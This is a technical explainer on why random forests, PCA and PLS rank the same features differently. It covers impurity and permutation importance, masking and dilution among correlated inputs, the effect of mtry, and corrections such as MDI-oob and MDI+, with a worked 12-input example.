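# Why random forests, PLS and PCA can rank the same features differently

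## Random forests, PCA, PLS and the rankings they produce

Random forests, principal component analysis (PCA) and partial least squares (PLS) are statistical methods for data with many variables. A random forest predicts an outcome by averaging the predictions of many decision trees. PCA condenses the variables into a few weighted sums that keep as much of their variation as possible. PLS also builds weighted sums, but chooses them for their relation to an outcome. Each method also gives every variable a score, which analysts use to rank the variables from most to least important. The three rankings can have different variables at the top, even when they come from the same data.

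A case from economics shows how far apart they can be. Attolico (2025), in *Opening the Black Box*, estimated Singapore's current economic growth from about seventy indicators, with data from 1990 to 2023, and recorded which indicators mattered most in each type of model. For the quarters after the COVID-19 crisis of 2020, three of the indicators came out like this:

| Indicator | PCA-based regression | PLS | Random forest |
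| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Industrial production | 1st (0.516) | 4th (2.121) | 2nd (0.208) |
| Air passenger arrivals | below 10th | 1st (2.917) | 10th (0.011) |
| Air cargo loaded | 2nd (0.324) | 6th (1.886) | 1st (0.405) |

The scores in brackets are on three different scales, so only the ranks can be compared across a row. Air passenger arrivals ranked first in the PLS model but had very little importance in the random forest and were not in the top ten of the PCA-based model.

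Industrial production came first in all three rankings over the whole forecasting period, though in the forest its lead was tiny (0.224 against 0.217 for air cargo) and the 95% intervals were wider than the scores. Two details complicate the comparison. Attolico's PCA-based score is a regression coefficient, so economic growth influenced it, whereas growth does not influence PCA on its own. The forest also forecast less accurately here. A test that keeps only models of statistically indistinguishable accuracy retained the PCA and PLS models and dropped the forest.

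### Tables, standardising and correlation

All three methods start from a table in which each row is one case, such as a patient or a quarter of the year, and each column is one measured variable. A column used to predict or describe is called a feature, or input. The column to be predicted is the outcome, written Y.

Columns often have very different units. *Principal component analysis* (Bro and Smilde, 2014) uses a table of 44 red wines and 14 chemical measurements, in which one wine has a carbon dioxide reading of 513.74 and a methanol reading of 0.18. A method that searches for large variation would pick up little besides carbon dioxide because of the units. The usual remedy is to standardise each column by subtracting its mean from every value and then dividing by its standard deviation, which is the typical distance of a value from the mean. Every column then has a mean of 0 and a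 variance of 1, where variance is the average squared distance from the mean.

Covariance measures whether two columns move together. For each row, we multiply the two values' signed distances from their column means, then average these products over all rows. The result is positive if high values in one column tend to accompany high values in the other, negative if they tend to accompany low ones, and near zero if the columns have no straight-line relation. Its size depends on the columns' units. Correlation is the covariance of the two columns after standardising, so it doesn't depend on the units and always lies between −1 and 1.

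Inputs that rise and fall together form a correlated block, and they carry much the same information. Jolliffe and Cadima (2016), in *Principal component analysis*, give an example with 88 fossil teeth from an early mammal, each measured in nine ways. Two of the width measurements and one height measurement have pairwise correlations of at least 0.944. Any one of the three can be used to predict the other two quite well, so it is unclear what it would mean to call one of them "the important one".

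### Trees and forests

A decision tree predicts Y by sorting rows into groups. The algorithm picks one input and a cut-off, then splits all the rows into those below the cut-off and the rest. In the Singapore data, the first split might separate quarters in which industrial production grew by more than 2% from all other quarters. The algorithm then splits each group again, possibly on a different input, until the groups are small. The prediction for a new case is the average Y of the training rows in its group, or the most common category if Y is categorical.

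Each group is a node of the tree. A node's impurity measures how mixed its outcomes are. For numerical outcomes, impurity is usually the variance within the node. For categories, it is often the Gini index, the chance of mislabelling a row in the node by giving it a label drawn at random from the node's labels. A good split lowers impurity a lot.

Single trees are unstable because changing a few rows can alter the first split and everything below it. Bagging, short for "bootstrap aggregating", reduces this instability by averaging the predictions of many trees, each grown on its own bootstrap sample. To make a bootstrap sample, the computer draws rows at random from the original table, returning each row before the next draw, until the sample has as many rows as the table. Some rows appear in the sample several times, and in a large table about 37% do not appear at all.

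*Random Forests* (Breiman, 2001) combined this with a second source of randomness. Only a random selection of the inputs is available at each split, and a setting called mtry controls how many. *A Random Forest Guided Tour* (Biau and Scornet, 2015) lists a standard software package's defaults for numerical outcomes: 500 trees, no further splitting of groups with fewer than five rows, and an mtry of one third of the inputs. With 12 inputs, that means 4 candidates per split. Mtry affects rankings because an input can be chosen for a split when a better one is not among the candidates.

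O'Connell (2026), in *Random Forests as Statistical Procedures*, writes a forest's prediction as a weighted average of the outcomes in the training data. Each weight belongs to a training case, or row, and cases that often land in the same final group as the new case get more weight. The inputs, or columns, have no weights of their own, so ranking them takes a separate calculation, and there are several to choose from.

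### Weighted sums of inputs

In PCA and PLS the weights belong to columns. A weighted sum is the total, for each row, of the inputs multiplied by fixed weights. An average school grade, for example, is a weighted sum with equal weights. When the weights come from PCA or PLS, the sum is called a component. Bro and Smilde's first illustration uses ethanol and glycerol, which are correlated in the wines. Both get a weight of about 0.7, and the other twelve measurements get zero. The weights are 0.7 rather than 0.5 because, by convention, the squared weights must sum to one. Without some such rule, anyone could increase the variance of the sum just by doubling all the weights.

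PCA picks the weights that give the first component the greatest possible variance. If the rows are points in a cloud, this component runs along the cloud's longest axis. Each later component has the greatest variance among the weighted sums that are uncorrelated with the earlier ones. PCA does not use the outcome. In the standardised wine data, the first component captures 25% of the total variance. Each of the 14 measurements contributes about 7%, so this component captures as much as three or four of them. In the fossil teeth, the first component captures 78.8% and all nine weights have the same sign, which is why Jolliffe and Cadima interpret it as overall size. PCA does not show whether size helps to predict anything else about the animal.

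PLS chooses each component's weights to maximize its covariance with Y. *A New Approach to Age-Period-Cohort Analysis Using Partial Least Squares Regression* describes this as the main contrast with PCA, since the two methods share the same constraints: the squared weights sum to one, and the components are uncorrelated. *The Degrees of Freedom of Partial Least Squares Regression* (2010) describes an algorithm that finds the first component, subtracts from the inputs everything it accounts for, and then finds the direction of greatest covariance with Y in what remains. The algorithm repeats this for as many components as the analyst wants. An ordinary regression of Y on the components gives the predictions.

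*General Effect Modelling (GEM)* (2024) illustrates the difference between PCA and PLS with two inputs. The first PCA component follows the long axis of the data cloud and is better at reconstructing the inputs, while the first PLS component follows the direction that covaries most with the response and is better at predicting it. A component's covariance with the response can be high because the two are strongly correlated or because the component itself varies a lot, so PLS does not select for prediction alone. A weighted sum of several correlated inputs varies a lot, so the size of a correlated block still influences PLS, although a block with no relation to the response gains nothing from its size.

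### The scores behind the rankings

"Feature importance" can refer to any of the following quantities.

| Score | Method | Meaning |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Impurity importance (MDI), called Gini importance in classification | Random forest | Total reduction in node impurity credited to an input over all splits in the forest |
| Permutation importance | Any fitted predictor | Rise in the fitted model's prediction error when one input's values are shuffled |
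| Drop-and-refit importance (LOCO, for "leave one covariate out") | Any predictor | Rise in error after removing an input, or making it useless, and training the model again |
| Loading | PCA | Weight of an input in a PCA component |
| PLS weight | PLS | Weight of an input in a PLS component, set by its covariance with the part of the outcome not yet explained |
| Regression coefficient | PLS, or regression on PCA components | Change in the prediction when one input rises by one unit and the others stay fixed |
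| VIP score ("variable importance in projection") | PLS | An input's squared PLS weights, averaged over components by how much of the outcome each explains |

Permutation importance shuffles a feature's column without changing the fitted model, so the model loses whatever information it used from that column. Drop-and-refit importance removes the column and retrains the model, which can then use other features that carry the same information.

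VIP scores are scaled so that their squares average exactly 1 across the inputs, which is why 1 is the conventional cut-off. *Breath analysis by ultra-sensitive broadband laser spectroscopy detects SARS-CoV-2 infection* (2022) counts inputs above 1 as important and those below as unimportant. *DSC curve fingerprints directly encode mechanical properties of aluminum alloys* (2026) applies the same rule to 1,061 points on a temperature curve. Because the cut-off is relative to the average, at least one input must exceed 1 unless all the scores are equal, even in a model that predicts badly.

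Rankings often agree when the inputs are unrelated to each other. Greenwell and Boehmke, in *Variable Importance Plots*, simulated ten independent inputs, five of which affected the outcome. A single tree, a random forest and a set of boosted trees (trees grown one after another, each correcting the errors so far) all ranked those five in the same order and put the other five below them. In the forest, the best input scored 74.2 and the five with no effect scored between −2.00 and 1.05. A score can be negative because shuffling an irrelevant column sometimes reduces the error by chance. The comparison is a mild test, because all three models consist of trees.

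Greenwell and Boehmke also warn that scores specific to one type of model are not necessarily comparable with those of another, and that forest scores can be unreliable when inputs are highly correlated. Researchers still make such comparisons. *Beyond Feature Importance* (2026), for instance, takes importance scores from a forest and from PCA on the same synthetic data and checks how well each ranking recovers the features involved in planted patterns. The PCA results varied considerably more than the forest results.

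### An example with 12 inputs

A small artificial dataset is enough to make the three methods disagree completely. It has 12 standardised inputs and a standardised outcome Y:

| Inputs | Correlation within the group | Correlation of each input with Y |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A1 to A5 | 0.9 for every pair | 0.6 |
| B | (single input) | 0.5 |
| N1 to N6 | 0.9 for every pair | 0 |

Inputs from different groups are uncorrelated. All the variables follow a joint normal distribution, so every relation is linear and there are no interactions. The correlations are exact, as if the table had infinitely many rows, so sampling noise cannot cause any disagreement.

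For example, suppose Y is the yield of a chemical reactor. A1 to A5 are readings from five thermometers in the same tank, which mostly repeat one another. B is the acidity of the mixture. N1 to N6 are readings from six gauges on an unrelated machine, recorded in the same file.

Each method has a different winner:

- The first PCA component points to the N inputs. They are the largest correlated block, and their irrelevance to Y makes no difference to PCA.
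- PLS with one component points to the A inputs, because each of them has a higher correlation with Y than B has.
- Permutation importance in the best predictor, meaning the one with the smallest average squared error, points to B. Shuffling one thermometer does little damage while four near-copies remain intact, but nothing else in the table can stand in for acidity.

All of these results are calculated correctly. A single A input accounts for 36% of the variance of Y, and all five together account for only 39%, because each adds so little to the others. B accounts for 25%. An engineer who could keep only one instrument should keep a thermometer (an A input), while one who already had all 12 would lose most by losing B. The N inputs are useless in both cases, but they give the best short summary of the variation in the data.

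N1 to N6 have identical loadings, and A1 to A5 have identical PLS weights. In a real table with a few hundred rows, sampling noise would break these ties, so a report might name N4 or A2 as the top feature when the others in its group are just as good. A forest fitted to such a table would only approximate the best predictor, and its scores would also depend on mtry.

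## How feature sampling and splitting assign importance in a forest

Impurity importance (MDI) assigns each decrease in impurity to the feature that the algorithm chose for the split. A feature's score therefore depends partly on which other features were candidates for the same splits, and mtry sets how many candidates the algorithm considers at each split.

### One split, step by step

Biau and Scornet describe what the algorithm does at each node of a tree:

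1. Draw mtry of the inputs at random.
2. For each of these inputs, sort the node's rows by its values and try every cut-off halfway between two neighbouring values.
3. Calculate how much each cut-off would lower the impurity.
4. Split the rows at the cut-off with the largest decrease.

The next node gets a new draw. For a numerical outcome, the decrease in impurity is

V − w₁V₁ − w₂V₂

Here V is the variance of Y in the node, V₁ and V₂ are its variances in the two groups created by the split, and w₁ and w₂ are the fractions of the node's rows that go to each group. The expression simplifies to w₁w₂(m₁ − m₂)², where m₁ and m₂ are the groups' averages of Y. A cut-off scores well if it produces two groups of similar size with very different averages.

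For categories, the Gini index replaces the variance:

Gini = 1 − (p₁² + p₂² + …)

where p₁, p₂ and so on are the fractions of the node's rows in each category. The two measures are closely related. Li, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *A Debiased MDI Feature Importance Measure for Random Forests*, point out that if each category becomes a column of zeros and ones, the variances of those columns add up to the Gini index.

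For example, suppose a node has ten rows, five "yes" and five "no". Its Gini index is 0.5. The best cut-off separates them into a group with four "yes" and one "no" and a group with one "yes" and four "no". Each group has a Gini index of 0.32, so the decrease is 0.18. The input used for the split gets credit for the whole decrease, while another input in the draw that could have achieved a decrease of 0.17 gets no credit at this node.

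MDI weights each decrease by the size of the node:

MDI(X) = (1/M) × Σ (n(t)/n) × D(t)

The sum runs over every node t where the algorithm split on X, across all M trees. D(t) is the decrease at that node, n(t) is the number of rows in it, and n is the number of rows in the tree's sample. If the node above held 10 of 100 rows, the split would add 0.018 to the winning feature's total for that tree.

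### The root split in the 12-input example

The effect of a tree's first split, at its root, can be calculated exactly for the example with five thermometers (A1 to A5), one acidity reading (B) and six irrelevant gauges (N1 to N6). The inputs are normally distributed, so the best cut-off is the mean. Y has a variance of 1, and splitting an input at its mean lowers that variance by about 0.64 times the squared correlation between the input and Y. The reduction is 0.229 for an A input, 0.159 for B and zero for an N input.

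With enough data, the best input on offer always wins. Any A input beats B, and B beats any N input, so the outcome depends only on the draw. When mtry is 3, there are 220 possible draws. Of these, 185 include at least one A input, 15 include B but no A input, and 20 contain only N inputs. The same counting works for other values of mtry:

| mtry | Some A input wins | Each A input | B wins | Some N input wins |
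| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 41.7% | 8.3% | 8.3% | 50.0% |
| 3 | 84.1% | 16.8% | 6.8% | 9.1% |
| 4 | 92.9% | 18.6% | 4.0% | 3.0% |
| 12 | 100% | 20.0% | 0% | 0% |

The column for each A input assumes that chance breaks ties evenly. In a real dataset, one thermometer would have a slightly higher correlation with Y than the others, if only through sampling noise. With mtry at 12, that thermometer would be at the root of most trees, and the other four would appear there only because bootstrap samples differ. With mtry at 3, it can be at the root only when the draw includes it, which happens a quarter of the time. The other four are at the root of another 59% of trees, so the random draws spread credit over the correlated block.

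Smaller draws also allow trees to split on B at the root. With mtry at 12, no tree does, although B accounts for a quarter of the variance of Y. With mtry at 3, a tree splits on B first whenever the root's draw contains B but no thermometer.

This applies only to the first split. After a root split on A1, the rows in each half have similar temperatures, so splitting on a thermometer again lowers the variance less. Another split on A1 would lower the variance within a half by only about 0.09, while B, which is unrelated to temperature, can still lower it by the full 0.159. No other thermometer can match B, because A1 and any second thermometer together account for only 0.150 of the variance that remains in a half. After a root split on any A input, the tree therefore uses B for every second-level split where B is a candidate. The final MDI also depends on how deep the trees go and on the splits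 further down, so the percentages in the table are not importance scores.

### Masking

In *Understanding variable importances in forests of randomized trees*, Louppe, Wehenkel and colleagues (2013) worked out how importance adds up over whole trees in an idealised case with categorical inputs, unlimited data and infinitely many trees. Each node in these "totally randomized trees" splits on an input chosen at random from those not yet used on that branch, which amounts to setting mtry to 1. The tree grows until every branch has used every input.

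Their result uses mutual information, written I(X; Y), which is the average reduction in uncertainty about Y from learning X. The conditional version, I(X; Y | B), is the further reduction from learning X when the inputs in some set B are already known. With p inputs, their formula amounts to

MDI(X) = (1/p) × Σ (average of I(X; Y | B) over all sets B of k other inputs)

where the sum runs over k from 0 to p − 1. In other words, MDI averages how informative X is in every possible context: alone, after any one other input, after any two, and so on. Each size of context has the same weight. This average is also the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a joint payoff among players, a connection that *From global to local MDI variable importances for random forests* (2021) develops.

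In this case, the scores add up to the total information that the inputs carry about Y. An input scores zero if and only if it is uninformative in every context, and adding such an input to the table leaves the other scores unchanged.

None of the properties about irrelevant inputs holds when mtry exceeds 1. Louppe and colleagues show this with an input X1 that predicts Y perfectly and an input X2 that is a slightly noisy copy of X1. With mtry at 1, half the trees start with X1 and half with X2. This dilution leaves each with about half the score X1 would get if it were the only input. With mtry at 2, every tree starts with X1, which leaves nothing for X2 to explain, so X2 scores zero. It looks irrelevant although it is almost as informative as X1, an effect Louppe and colleagues call masking.

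Adding a useless third input while leaving mtry at 2 makes X2's score positive again, because one of the three possible draws now pairs X2 with the useless input, and the tree then splits on X2. Irrelevant inputs have the same effect in the 12-input example. Without the six N inputs, every draw of three would include a thermometer, so B would never be chosen for the root split. B gets 6.8% of root splits at mtry 3 only because the irrelevant inputs are there.

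Masking can change a ranking even when sampling noise plays no part. Louppe and colleagues took a digital display with seven lights, treated the lights as inputs, and used them to predict which of the ten digits was showing. They obtained these scores, in bits:

| Light | mtry 1 | mtry 3 | mtry 7 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Lower left | 0.658 | 0.778 | 0.835 |
| Upper left | 0.583 | 0.715 | 0.799 |
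| Middle | 0.543 | 0.484 | 0.412 |
| Upper right | 0.532 | 0.496 | 0.475 |
| Top | 0.414 | 0.327 | 0.306 |
| Bottom | 0.368 | 0.392 | 0.372 |
| Lower right | 0.221 | 0.126 | 0.120 |

Every column adds up to 3.321 bits, the information needed to identify one of ten equally likely digits. With mtry at 7, the root split always uses one of the two left-hand lights, so their scores rise and most of the others fall. The middle light drops from third place to fourth, and the top light from fifth to sixth. The data are the same in every column, so these changes come only from mtry.

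Ordinary forests differ from this setting because they make two-way splits and can use a numerical input many times on one branch. However, Louppe's later thesis, *Understanding Random Forests* (2014), notes that the version with mtry above 1 exactly matches a random forest when the inputs are yes/no and data is unlimited.

### Numerical inputs and additive effects

Scornet (2020), in *Trees, forests, and impurity-based variable importance in regression*, studied ordinary two-way splits on numerical inputs. He starts from the fact that, for any regression tree, the variance of Y in the training data equals the sum of all the MDI scores plus the tree's training error. Each split moves some variance from the error to the score of one input.

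Scornet proved how the total divides among the inputs when they are independent and the outcome is a sum of separate effects, one curve per input, plus noise. The MDI of each input then approaches the variance of its own curve, provided that the trees are deep but their final groups still contain many rows. Permutation importance estimates the same quantity in this setting, apart from a factor of 2.

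When effects are linear, a strong independent input delays the splits on a weaker one but doesn't change its final score, so masking does no lasting harm. Take Y = 2X1 + X2 plus noise, with both inputs independent and spread evenly between 0 and 1. The best cut-off is always the middle of the remaining range. For an input with coefficient a, the first split lowers the variance by a²/16. Halving the range divides the possible reduction by four, so the next round of splits on that input lowers the variance by a further a²/64, and the series adds up to a²/12. At the root, splitting on X1 therefore lowers the variance by 0.25, compared with 0.0625 for X2. After one split on X1, the next round of splits on either input would lower it by 0.0625. The final scores are 1/3 for X1 and 1/12 for X2, whatever the order of the splits.

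This guarantee does not hold when features are correlated. In another of Scornet's models, Y is the sum of two correlated inputs, X1 and X2, plus a multiple of an independent input X3. In one version, X1 and X2 always fall in the same half of their range but are otherwise unrelated, which gives a correlation of 0.75. A root split on X1 also separates low values of X2 from high ones, so the tree assigns both effects to X1. The root splits on X3 only if X3's coefficient is more than 2, even though X1 and X2 each have a coefficient of 1.

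In that version, the scores of X1 and X2 must add up to 0.292, but their individual shares are not fixed. In a tree that splits on X1 first, X1 scores 0.271 and X2 scores 0.021. In a tree that splits on X2 first, the scores are reversed. One input can therefore score 13 times as much as the other, even though they have identical roles in the model. Averaging over many trees with different first splits brings both scores to about 0.146, which is Scornet's reason for using many randomised trees when inputs are correlated.

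Even the balanced score is higher than the 0.083 that an independent input with the same coefficient would get. This inflation occurs because two correlated inputs push Y in the same direction. Scornet notes that the effect reverses if the correlation is negative or the coefficients have opposite signs. Interactions between inputs can also make equally good trees produce different scores, even without correlation.

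### Weak and uninformative inputs

Low mtry values give weak inputs more chances to be chosen for a split. In their review, *Hyperparameters and Tuning Strategies for Random Forest*, Probst, Wright and Boulesteix (2019) found that forests with a low mtry make better use of inputs with moderate effects, which stronger inputs would otherwise mask. Grömping, in a study they reviewed, found that raising mtry lowered the importance of weak inputs. Combining a low mtry with small trees made the scores of all the inputs more equal. Probst and colleagues describe research on how the settings affect importance as "still in its infancy", and most of what they report concerns permutation importance.

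In *Randomization Can Reduce Both Bias and Variance*, Liu and Mazumder (2024) constructed a case where the weak input matters for prediction. Y rises steadily with X1 and drops by 1 when X2 is between 0.60 and 0.65. The drop affects only about 5% of the rows, and a tree needs two cuts to isolate them. The first cut does little to improve the fit on its own, so trees tend to split on X1 when both inputs are available. Test error was 0.046 with 500 trees that could always choose between both inputs, and 0.029 with 500 trees that had one random input available at each split. Liu and Mazumder measured accuracy rather than importance, but an input's MDI comes only from splits that use it, so the same random draws that improved the predictions also gave X2 more chances to gain MDI.

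With a low mtry, some draws contain no relevant inputs. Suppose 5 inputs out of 1,000 are relevant. A common default for classification is the square root of the number of inputs, here about 31, and about 85% of draws of that size would miss all five. With the usual regression default of one third of the inputs, only about 13% would. This is why Probst and colleagues recommend a high mtry when few inputs are relevant and a low one when many are.

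A split on a useless input may do limited damage. According to Biau and Scornet, such splits tend to fall near the edge of the node. Nearly all the rows then stay together, and a later split on a better input can still use them.

Different values of mtry often give similar predictive accuracy. In a study of 38 datasets that Probst and colleagues cite, tuning mtry improved the AUC by only 0.006 on average. (The AUC is the chance that a classifier scores a random positive case above a random negative one.) An analyst could therefore choose among several values of mtry with almost the same accuracy and, as the digital display shows, get different rankings.

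### Credit for fitting noise

MDI also has biases unrelated to correlation. One favours inputs with many distinct values. A yes/no input has only one possible cut-off, while a numerical input with 200 different values has 199. The more cut-offs the algorithm tries, the more likely it is that one looks good by chance.

The bias is worse because MDI uses the same rows to choose a split and to score it. The decrease can never be negative on those rows, so a useless input's score rises with almost every split that uses it, and later splits cannot lower it. If a tree keeps splitting until every group is pure, its training error is zero, and by Scornet's identity its MDI scores must add up to the whole variance of Y, including the noise. In the 12-input example, the inputs can explain only 64% of the variance, so the other 36% of the total MDI in fully grown trees would come from fitting noise.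 Scornet advises against ever using MDI from fully grown trees, but the usual default for classification lets trees grow until a final group may contain a single row.

Li and colleagues put a limit on how much credit noise can earn. Under their assumptions, the expected total MDI of all the uninformative inputs is at most

C × d × log(np) / m

where d is the greatest depth of a tree, m is the smallest number of rows allowed in a final group, n is the number of rows, p is the number of inputs, and C is a constant. Larger final groups therefore reduce the bias directly, while extra inputs increase it only slowly. The result allows the relevant inputs to be correlated with one another, as A1 to A5 are, but the uninformative inputs must be independent of one another and of the relevant ones. It therefore does not cover the 12-input example, where every pair of the uninformative inputs N1 to N6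 has a correlation of 0.9.

They also tested how badly this can distort a ranking. They simulated 1,000 rows and 50 inputs with between 2 and 51 distinct values, and made five of the ten inputs with the fewest values relevant. This is a deliberately hard case for MDI. They measured each ranking by its AUC, which here is the chance that a randomly chosen relevant input ranks above a randomly chosen irrelevant one. Random guessing would give 0.5. For classification, the results were:

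| Importance score | Final groups of 1 row or more | Final groups of 100 rows or more |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary MDI | 0.12 | 0.63 |
| Impurity decreases recalculated on out-of-bag rows | 0.18 | 0.60 |
| Permutation importance | 0.49 | 0.50 |
| MDI corrected with artificial useless inputs | 0.56 | 0.55 |
| MDI-oob | 0.76 | 0.75 |

In deep trees, ordinary mean decrease in impurity (MDI) ranked the inputs almost backwards. Requiring more samples in each leaf removed much of the problem without a new importance score. Permutation importance did no better than guessing, probably because the signal was so weak that the forest predicted poorly.

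### Corrections

MDI-oob, the most successful score in that table, is Li and colleagues' own correction. They showed that an input's MDI equals the covariance, on the training rows, between Y and the input's contribution to the tree's predictions. MDI-oob instead calculates this covariance on the out-of-bag rows, which are the rows missing from a tree's bootstrap sample. An input that only fitted noise has no systematic relation to Y in those rows, so its score is about as likely to be negative as positive. Recalculating the impurity decreases themselves on out-of-bag rows hardly helps, because they are still almost always positive.

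Another approach, the conditional inference forest, chooses the input for each split with a statistical test before looking for a cut-off, so inputs with many possible cut-offs no longer have an advantage. In the same simulation, conditional inference forests with deep trees reached an AUC of 0.65.

These corrections deal with noise but do not settle how to divide importance among correlated inputs. Li and colleagues also tested MDI-oob on fruit fly genomic data, but they first shuffled the irrelevant columns to break their links with the relevant ones, and they list correlated inputs among the open questions. *Null importance* (2026) explains why the problem is hard to solve by choosing a definition. MDI mixes an input's relation to Y on its own, its relation to Y given the other inputs, and the settings of the algorithm, so a score of zero has no single meaning. If two inputs carry the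 same information, both can score well even though either one could be dropped. A2, for example, adds only about 0.2% to the explained variance of Y once the other four thermometers are available, but it is used for the first split in as many trees as any of them.

MDI+ is designed to reduce bias from both correlation and noise. *Integrating Random Forests and Generalized Linear Models for Improved Accuracy and Interpretability* (Agarwal, Kenney and colleagues, 2023) bases it on the fact that a decision tree is equivalent to a linear regression. Each split becomes a column with positive values for rows on one side, negative values for rows on the other, and zeros for rows outside the node. An ordinary regression of Y on these columns reproduces the tree's predictions exactly. The MDI of an input is then the R² (share of variance explained) on the training data when Y is regressed on only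 the columns from that input's splits.

Viewed as a regression, MDI has the faults of one fitted without shrinkage and scored on its own training data. MDI+ applies the usual remedies by shrinking the regression coefficients and measuring the fit on rows that the tree did not use. It also adds the original input as a column, so the regression can fit a smooth trend without building it from steps. Agarwal and colleagues report that MDI+ often beat the next-best score by more than 10% at identifying relevant inputs, and that it reduced the bias in simulations with highly correlated inputs.

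Liang, Rewolinski and colleagues (2025) extended the method in *Local MDI+* to give every row its own importance scores. They describe the correlation bias in the same terms as masking. A tree typically uses one of several similar inputs for an early split, which raises that input's score and lowers the others'. On twelve real datasets, they trained new models on only the inputs that each method ranked highest. Predictive performance was on average 10% better with the inputs from Local MDI+ than with those from existing methods. Its rankings also changed less when they refitted the forest with a different random seed.

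*Decorrelated feature importance from local sample weighting* (2025) changes the forest instead. Its algorithm weights the rows in each node to make the inputs less correlated, then picks the split with the largest weighted decrease in impurity. This addresses the competition between similar inputs at the split, where it arises. But the scores describe the new forest, so they cannot explain the predictions of an ordinary forest that an analyst has already fitted.

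## What correlation does to permutation importance

Permutation importance measures how much the finished forest's predictions rely on a feature, while MDI describes how the trees grew. Careful experiments have found that correlation between inputs can either lower or raise permutation importance. Their results differ mostly because they held different things constant while changing the correlation.

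### The calculation

Breiman's version uses out-of-bag rows, so each tree predicts only rows that played no part in growing it. For each tree, the computer does three things:

1. It predicts Y for the tree's out-of-bag rows and records the error.
2. It shuffles the values of input X among those rows and leaves the other columns alone.
3. It predicts Y again with the same tree and records the new error.

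The importance of X is the average rise in error over all M trees:

I(X) = (1/M) × Σ (error of tree t on its shuffled rows − error of tree t on its original rows)

The error is the average squared error for a numerical outcome and the share of rows the tree gets wrong for a categorical one. A tree that never splits on X contributes zero to X's importance.

Bénard, Da Veiga and Scornet (2021), in *MDA for random forests*, found three definitions of permutation importance in wide use. The Python library scikit-learn measures the error of the whole forest on separate test rows. The R package ranger follows the steps above. Another R package, randomForestSRC, also offers a version that averages the trees' out-of-bag predictions before measuring the error. With unlimited data, the scikit-learn and ranger versions approach the same value. The third approaches half that value if the inputs are independent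 or their effects add up, so the rankings agree. If the inputs are correlated and interact, the rankings can differ.

### The score in the best possible predictor

Gregorutti, Michel and Saint-Pierre (2013), in *Correlation and variable importance in random forests*, worked out the effect of correlation in a case simple enough for exact formulas. The inputs and Y follow a joint normal distribution, so the best predictor is a weighted sum:

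prediction = β₁X₁ + β₂X₂ + …

Suppose we shuffle X₁. Each row gets a new value X₁′ from the same column, unrelated to the rest of the row, and the prediction changes by β₁(X₁′ − X₁). The best predictor's errors are unrelated to this change, so the average squared error rises by the average of β₁²(X₁′ − X₁)². Two unrelated values from one column have an average squared difference of twice the column's variance. The importance is therefore

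I(X) = 2 × β² × (variance of X)

The correlation between inputs does not appear in this formula, but it does affect β. Take p standardised inputs, where every pair has correlation c and every input has correlation τ with a standardised Y. Each input's correlation with Y combines its own coefficient with what it picks up from the other p − 1 inputs:

τ = β + (p − 1)cβ

Solving for β gives

β = τ / (1 − c + pc)

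I(X) = 2(τ / (1 − c + pc))²

An input that is unrelated to all the others has β = τ and scores 2τ².

In the 12-input example, each thermometer (A1 to A5) has τ = 0.6, c = 0.9 and p = 5. Its coefficient is 0.6/4.6, or 0.13, and its score is 0.034. Acidity (B) has a coefficient of 0.5 and a score of 0.5, about 15 times as high, although every thermometer correlates more strongly with Y. The best predictor has an average squared error of 0.359. Shuffling one thermometer raises the error to 0.393, while shuffling B raises it to 0.859.

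The number of thermometers in the table decides which input comes first:

| Thermometers in the table | Score of each thermometer | Score of B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.72 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 0.20 | 0.50 |
| 3 | 0.092 | 0.50 |
| 5 | 0.034 | 0.50 |
| 10 | 0.009 | 0.50 |

A single thermometer ranks above B. Adding a second one puts B on top, although nothing about the reactor has changed. This effect is called dilution. The score is proportional to the square of the coefficient, so splitting the coefficient equally between two thermometers cuts each one's score to a quarter of the original.

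Negative correlation between inputs raises their permutation importance. Two inputs that each have a correlation of 0.4 with Y score 0.32 each if they are uncorrelated with each other, and 1.28 each if their correlation with each other is −0.5. Gregorutti and colleagues explain that the predictor needs both inputs in the second case because they move in opposite directions.

The formula also covers curved effects if they add up without interactions. The score is then twice the variance of the input's own curve, as Scornet found for independent inputs. The formula does not apply directly to classification, where shuffling an input affects the score only if it changes the predicted category.

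All these scores are for the best possible predictor. A forest grown on a finite dataset only approximates that predictor, and it can use correlated inputs differently from independent ones as a result.

### Experiments that found dilution

Gregorutti and colleagues compared the permutation importance given by their formula with scores from forests of 1,000 trees. They varied the correlation between two inputs, the strength of their relation to Y, and the number of correlated inputs, from 2 to 62. The forests' scores followed the formula's curves in all three cases.

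They also showed how dilution can mislead someone who wants a short list of inputs. In their example, two inputs had τ = 0.7 and a correlation of 0.9 with each other, and four independent inputs had τ = 0.6. The formula gives 0.27 for each of the pair and 0.72 for each of the four, so the two most informative inputs rank fifth and sixth. If the analyst drops one of the pair and recalculates, the other's score rises to 0.98 and it ranks first. Gregorutti and colleagues therefore recommend recalculating the scores after each removal.

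Genuer, Poggi and Tuleau (2008), in *Random Forests: some methodological insights*, had already tested the effect of copies on a harder problem. They simulated 100 rows in two categories, with six relevant inputs and 194 irrelevant ones. The relevant inputs formed two nearly independent groups of three, and input 3 was the most important.

They first varied mtry. Raising it from the default of 14 to 100 more than doubled the scores of the relevant inputs, and raising it to 200 increased them further. One reason is that small draws often miss all six relevant inputs. This happens in about 64% of draws of 14 inputs, compared with about 1% of draws of 100.

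Genuer and colleagues then fixed mtry at 100 and added 1, 10 or 20 copies of input 3, each correlated with it at 0.9. The scores in input 3's group fell steadily as they added copies, while the scores in the other group did not change. Even with 20 copies, the highest score in input 3's group was still about a third of input 3's original score, and every input in the group could be distinguished from noise. When they copied the best input of each group equally often, both groups lost importance but their relative standing stayed the same.

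The formula for equally correlated inputs predicts a much larger fall, by a factor of 361 for 21 interchangeable inputs. But the copies were probably not interchangeable. If a copy is input 3 plus unrelated noise, it adds nothing once input 3 is available, so the best predictor would ignore it and input 3 would keep its full score. A forest cannot ignore the copies completely, because it draws 100 candidates from 220 inputs, so more than half of the draws leave out input 3 and a copy can take its place. A threefold fall lies between the two extremes, which is plausible for a forest that uses the copies some of the time.

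### Experiments that found inflation

In the same year, *Conditional variable importance for random forests* (Strobl, Boulesteix and colleagues, 2008) reported that forests overestimate the importance of correlated inputs. Genuer and colleagues knew of this result but wrote that they did not see the effect in their own data.

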